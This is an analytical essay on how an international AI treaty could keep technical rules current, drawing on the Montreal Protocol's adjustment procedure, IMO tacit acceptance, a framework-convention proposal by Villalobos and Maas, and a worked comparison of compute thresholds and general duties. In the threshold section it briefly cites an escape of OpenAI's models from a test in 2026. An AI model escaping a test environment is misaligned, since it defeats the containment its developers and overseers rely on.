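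The UN's scientific panel on AI could do some of the technical work for drafters, leaving them more time to write the rules. Radio Algérie's *The UN Launches a Commission on "Human Control" of AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the panel's formation in February. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed five months later, in July, which is quick by UN standards.

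Publishing early drafts would also help, because lawyers could start using a text at first reading instead of waiting about three more years for the final version. The United States suggested asking governments for written comments before the first reading was complete. The Netherlands doubted that comments on a few articles at a time would be worth much, since later articles often resolve uncertainties in earlier ones. An AI text of a dozen articles would largely avoid this problem if the drafters published it whole. They should also date each version and mark the articles that propose new law. Otherwise a judge could treat a first attempt as settled, as the ICJ came close to doing with the necessity article.

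### How treaties keep technical rules current

Governments have two main ways to keep a treaty up to date. They can start with a framework convention, which sets out aims, broad duties and regular meetings, and leave the detail to later treaties called protocols, which bind only the states that ratify them. Or they can separate a treaty's technical rules from the rest, often in an annex, and agree on a simpler procedure for changing them. The ozone treaties do both. Governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and use.

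*Article 6* of the Protocol, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, requires members to review the limits at least every four years. They convene panels of experts at least a year before each review, and each panel must report within a year. There are now three panels, one each on the science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, according to the Secretariat.

Members can then tighten the limits through what the Protocol calls an adjustment. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the procedure:

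1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting.
2. Members try to reach a consensus.
3. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

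For example, members adopted an adjustment in Quito on 9 November 2018, and it was in force by 21 June 2019, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023). Including the six months' notice before adoption, such a change takes a little over a year from proposal to binding rule.

Amendments, which members have to ratify, are slower than adjustments. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* allows a fair comparison, because members adopted both at meetings in 1990, 1992 and 1997. Each time, the adjustments took effect the following year and the amendment a year after that. The difference in coverage was much greater, because an adjustment bound every member at once, while it took until 2014 for every member to ratify all four amendments adopted in the 1990s.

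Adjustments work only within limits that governments have already accepted. Members can use an adjustment to cut production of a listed chemical faster, but they need an amendment to add a new chemical. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced some of the banned chemicals in refrigerators but warm the climate, were not on the list. Members discussed them for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment. They adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. In an AI treaty, a similar procedure could change the amount of computing power that triggers a test, but it probably could not extend the treaty to a new kind of danger.

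National courts may not enforce every later decision either. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to stop producing by 2005 except for critical uses. Members deadlocked over these exceptions in November 2003, so they held an extra meeting the following March and let the United States use 8,942 tonnes. An environmental group argued that the US government had broken the decision's conditions by allowing too much new production when stocks were available.

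The court held that US courts could not enforce the members' decision as law. If they could, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. Adjustments had a stronger legal basis, because Congress had included them in its statutory definition of the Protocol. But Congress was cautious when it ordered the phase-out of methyl bromide, and tied the timetable to the Protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998. Congress might be at least as reluctant to accept AI rules that other countries could later tighten by a vote.

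Maritime law uses a different procedure that treats silence as consent. The main treaty on safety at sea dates from 1974, and changes to most of its technical annexes take effect automatically unless enough states object. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, a change is blocked if objections come from more than a third of the member states, or from states that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Changes generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The previous version, from 1960, required states to accept each change actively, and none of the six sets of changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever got enough acceptances.

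The tonnage rule lets the states with the largest fleets protect their interests. An AI treaty could likewise let states with half of the world's AI computing power block a change. That might persuade the United States to join, but it might also let the United States block changes alone.

### The case for a framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention may be the most practical way to govern AI internationally. They fear that governments will otherwise split into rival groups and develop diverging laws on the same technology. The United States and its allies might agree on a model safety treaty that only lightly restricted their own companies. China might lead a second group, including countries the first left out, with stricter rules on risk and strong duties to share the benefits of AI.

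A framework convention could start with duties vague enough for both groups to accept. It would also guarantee every member a place in later negotiations, which matters to countries that would otherwise be left out while their rivals wrote the rules. Governments could postpone the details until they knew more about what AI can do and which precautions work. Villalobos and Maas contrast this with a single detailed treaty, which could lock in its rules for decades because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

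They acknowledge that governments may do only the minimum that a vague duty requires, or ratify the framework convention and then refuse to join its protocols. The treaty could then look comprehensive but achieve little, and draw attention away from better solutions. The need for a framework convention is also a sign that governments disagree, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

The record on timing is mostly discouraging. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect eleven and twenty-two years after the UN climate convention did, and two protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after that convention did. A long gap isn't inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention did.

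Villalobos and Maas therefore want a hybrid treaty, with specific duties on matters where governments already agree and vague ones on the rest. It would list the protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It would also create a basic system for checking compliance, which members could improve at their regular conference without a new treaty. States that met the treaty's standards could get access to each other's markets or to certain benefits of AI.

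The list of protocols would help to keep governments negotiating, though governments with a duty to negotiate could still fail to agree. The larger weakness is the assumption that governments already agree on much. Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can support these goals and still oppose every proposed test.

One of their suggested bans also shows how quickly specific wording can become outdated. In 2024 they proposed that the convention might prohibit highly advanced AI systems capable of "longer-range planning". Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long software projects, so a literal reading of the ban could cover ordinary commercial products. Villalobos and Maas worried about this danger in detailed treaties, and the specific parts of their hybrid would face it too.

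### One clause written two ways

Many people object to early rules on AI because the drafters may build in mistaken assumptions. Supporters reply that a general duty can outlast any technical threshold. Both claims are easier to judge with an example. Suppose experts want governments to make developers check models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. They could write the clause in either of these forms:

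- **Fixed threshold:** Each state shall require an assessment of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before its release.
- **General duty:** Each state shall require an assessment of every model that may have dangerous capabilities before its release.

The first version is easy to apply on the day it is written, because a developer can count operations. But suppose that each year better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability, though the true rate could be faster or slower. After eight years, the time an ordinary ILC topic takes, developers could build an equally capable model with about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1/250 of the threshold, so the first version would not apply to the model. The second version would still cover it, but governments would have more room to argue about what the clause required.

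| What happens later | Fixed threshold | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers get the same abilities from less computing power | Misses the new models | Still covers them |
| Cheaper chips make very large training runs common | Covers many models that add no new danger | Covers only those that may be dangerous |
| A government denies that it had to require an assessment | Training records could settle the matter | The dispute may turn on expert opinion |
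| A developer runs a weak test and finds nothing | Arguably satisfied | Arguably satisfied |
| A model causes harm during a test inside the company | Does not require an assessment in time | Does not require an assessment in time |

The general duty holds up better as the technology advances, which supports the reply to the objection. But the last row of the table supports the objection, because both versions are based on the assumption that the danger begins when a company releases a model. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in 2026 already makes that assumption doubtful. General wording keeps a rule usable when the numbers change, but it doesn't help if the drafters misjudge how harm will happen. The test of "physical consequences" in the ILC's 2001 articles has a similar weakness.

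Drafters could combine the two versions. The main text would state the general duty, and an annex would set a threshold above which governments must presume that a model may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act already uses a computing power threshold in roughly this way. The annex could also list the stages at which developers must test a model, such as before they connect it to the internet or use it widely inside the company. An expert panel could review the annex every year, and governments could change it by a vote like the one in the Montreal Protocol.

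This would reduce the risk of outdated rules but not remove it. If the panel noticed a new danger that the general duty did not cover, governments would need an ordinary amendment. Governments might also fail to agree on a new threshold, which would leave the old one in force. The drafters could guard against that by making the threshold expire after, say, three years. The general duty would remain, and governments that wanted a clear threshold would have a reason to agree on a new one.

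### Experts, negotiators and national legislatures

Governments can also act without waiting for an expert text. The few states that host leading developers could negotiate with each other, or each country could pass its own law and hope others copy it.

Direct negotiation is better for limits that a government will accept only if its rivals do the same. If the United States and China wanted to delay a dangerous kind of training run, each would need a way to check what the other was doing, so they would have to decide which data centres inspectors could visit and what secrets the inspectors could see. Independent experts can propose such terms but can't commit either country to them, because they do not control the data centres.

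A treaty negotiated by a small group can also gain members later. The United States and 24 other countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Its members set up a fund in the early 1990s to help developing countries comply, and every country had joined by 2008. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which governments negotiated in the Council of Europe, has spread less evenly. According to Villalobos and Maas, Brazil joined only in 2022 and India still had not joined in 2024, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations. If a few AI powers wrote the first treaty, they would probably need to offer other countries a reason to join, such as help with testing or access to safer models.

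National law is better at controlling companies. A legislature can order a developer to test a model and let a regulator fine it for refusing, which no expert body can do. It can also correct a mistake without asking other countries. Foreign companies may follow the law to keep selling in that market, and other governments may copy it. Villalobos and Maas note that scholars have described such effects for rules made in Brussels, California and Beijing.

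Copying a law spreads its mistakes as well as its strengths, and can leave gaps between countries. The EU and California already use computing thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. National laws also do little for a country harmed by a foreign model, unless the developer's home government chooses to act on that country's behalf.

Expert drafting is better for explaining how existing international duties apply to AI, because the answer should not depend on which government has the most bargaining power. Experts can also work on questions that officials avoid, such as when a state should have known about a dangerous model. States without large AI companies would have more influence over an expert text than over a bargain between two powers, if the drafters asked for their views.

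Experts could contribute to direct negotiations by preparing the wording in advance. In 1981 the Netherlands suggested that governments should first discuss the political options for a treaty and then ask the ILC to "translate" them into legal language. Governments would then choose between the alternative texts. For AI, one version of a clause might require a warning within 24 hours of any serious incident, while another might require it only when harm to a foreign country was likely. Italy and Spain also liked the idea of alternative texts, but the Council of Europe's secretariat warned that such texts could reopen the whole debate and harden positions. This risk is smaller before governments have committed themselves in public, which is a reason to start early.

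For national law, the most useful thing experts could write might be a standard form for reporting AI incidents, with agreed definitions and a short list of facts that every report must include. Legislatures could attach it to very different laws. If the EU, California and China all used it, a regulator that learned of a dangerous failure could forward the report to its counterparts abroad without first working out how their laws defined an incident.
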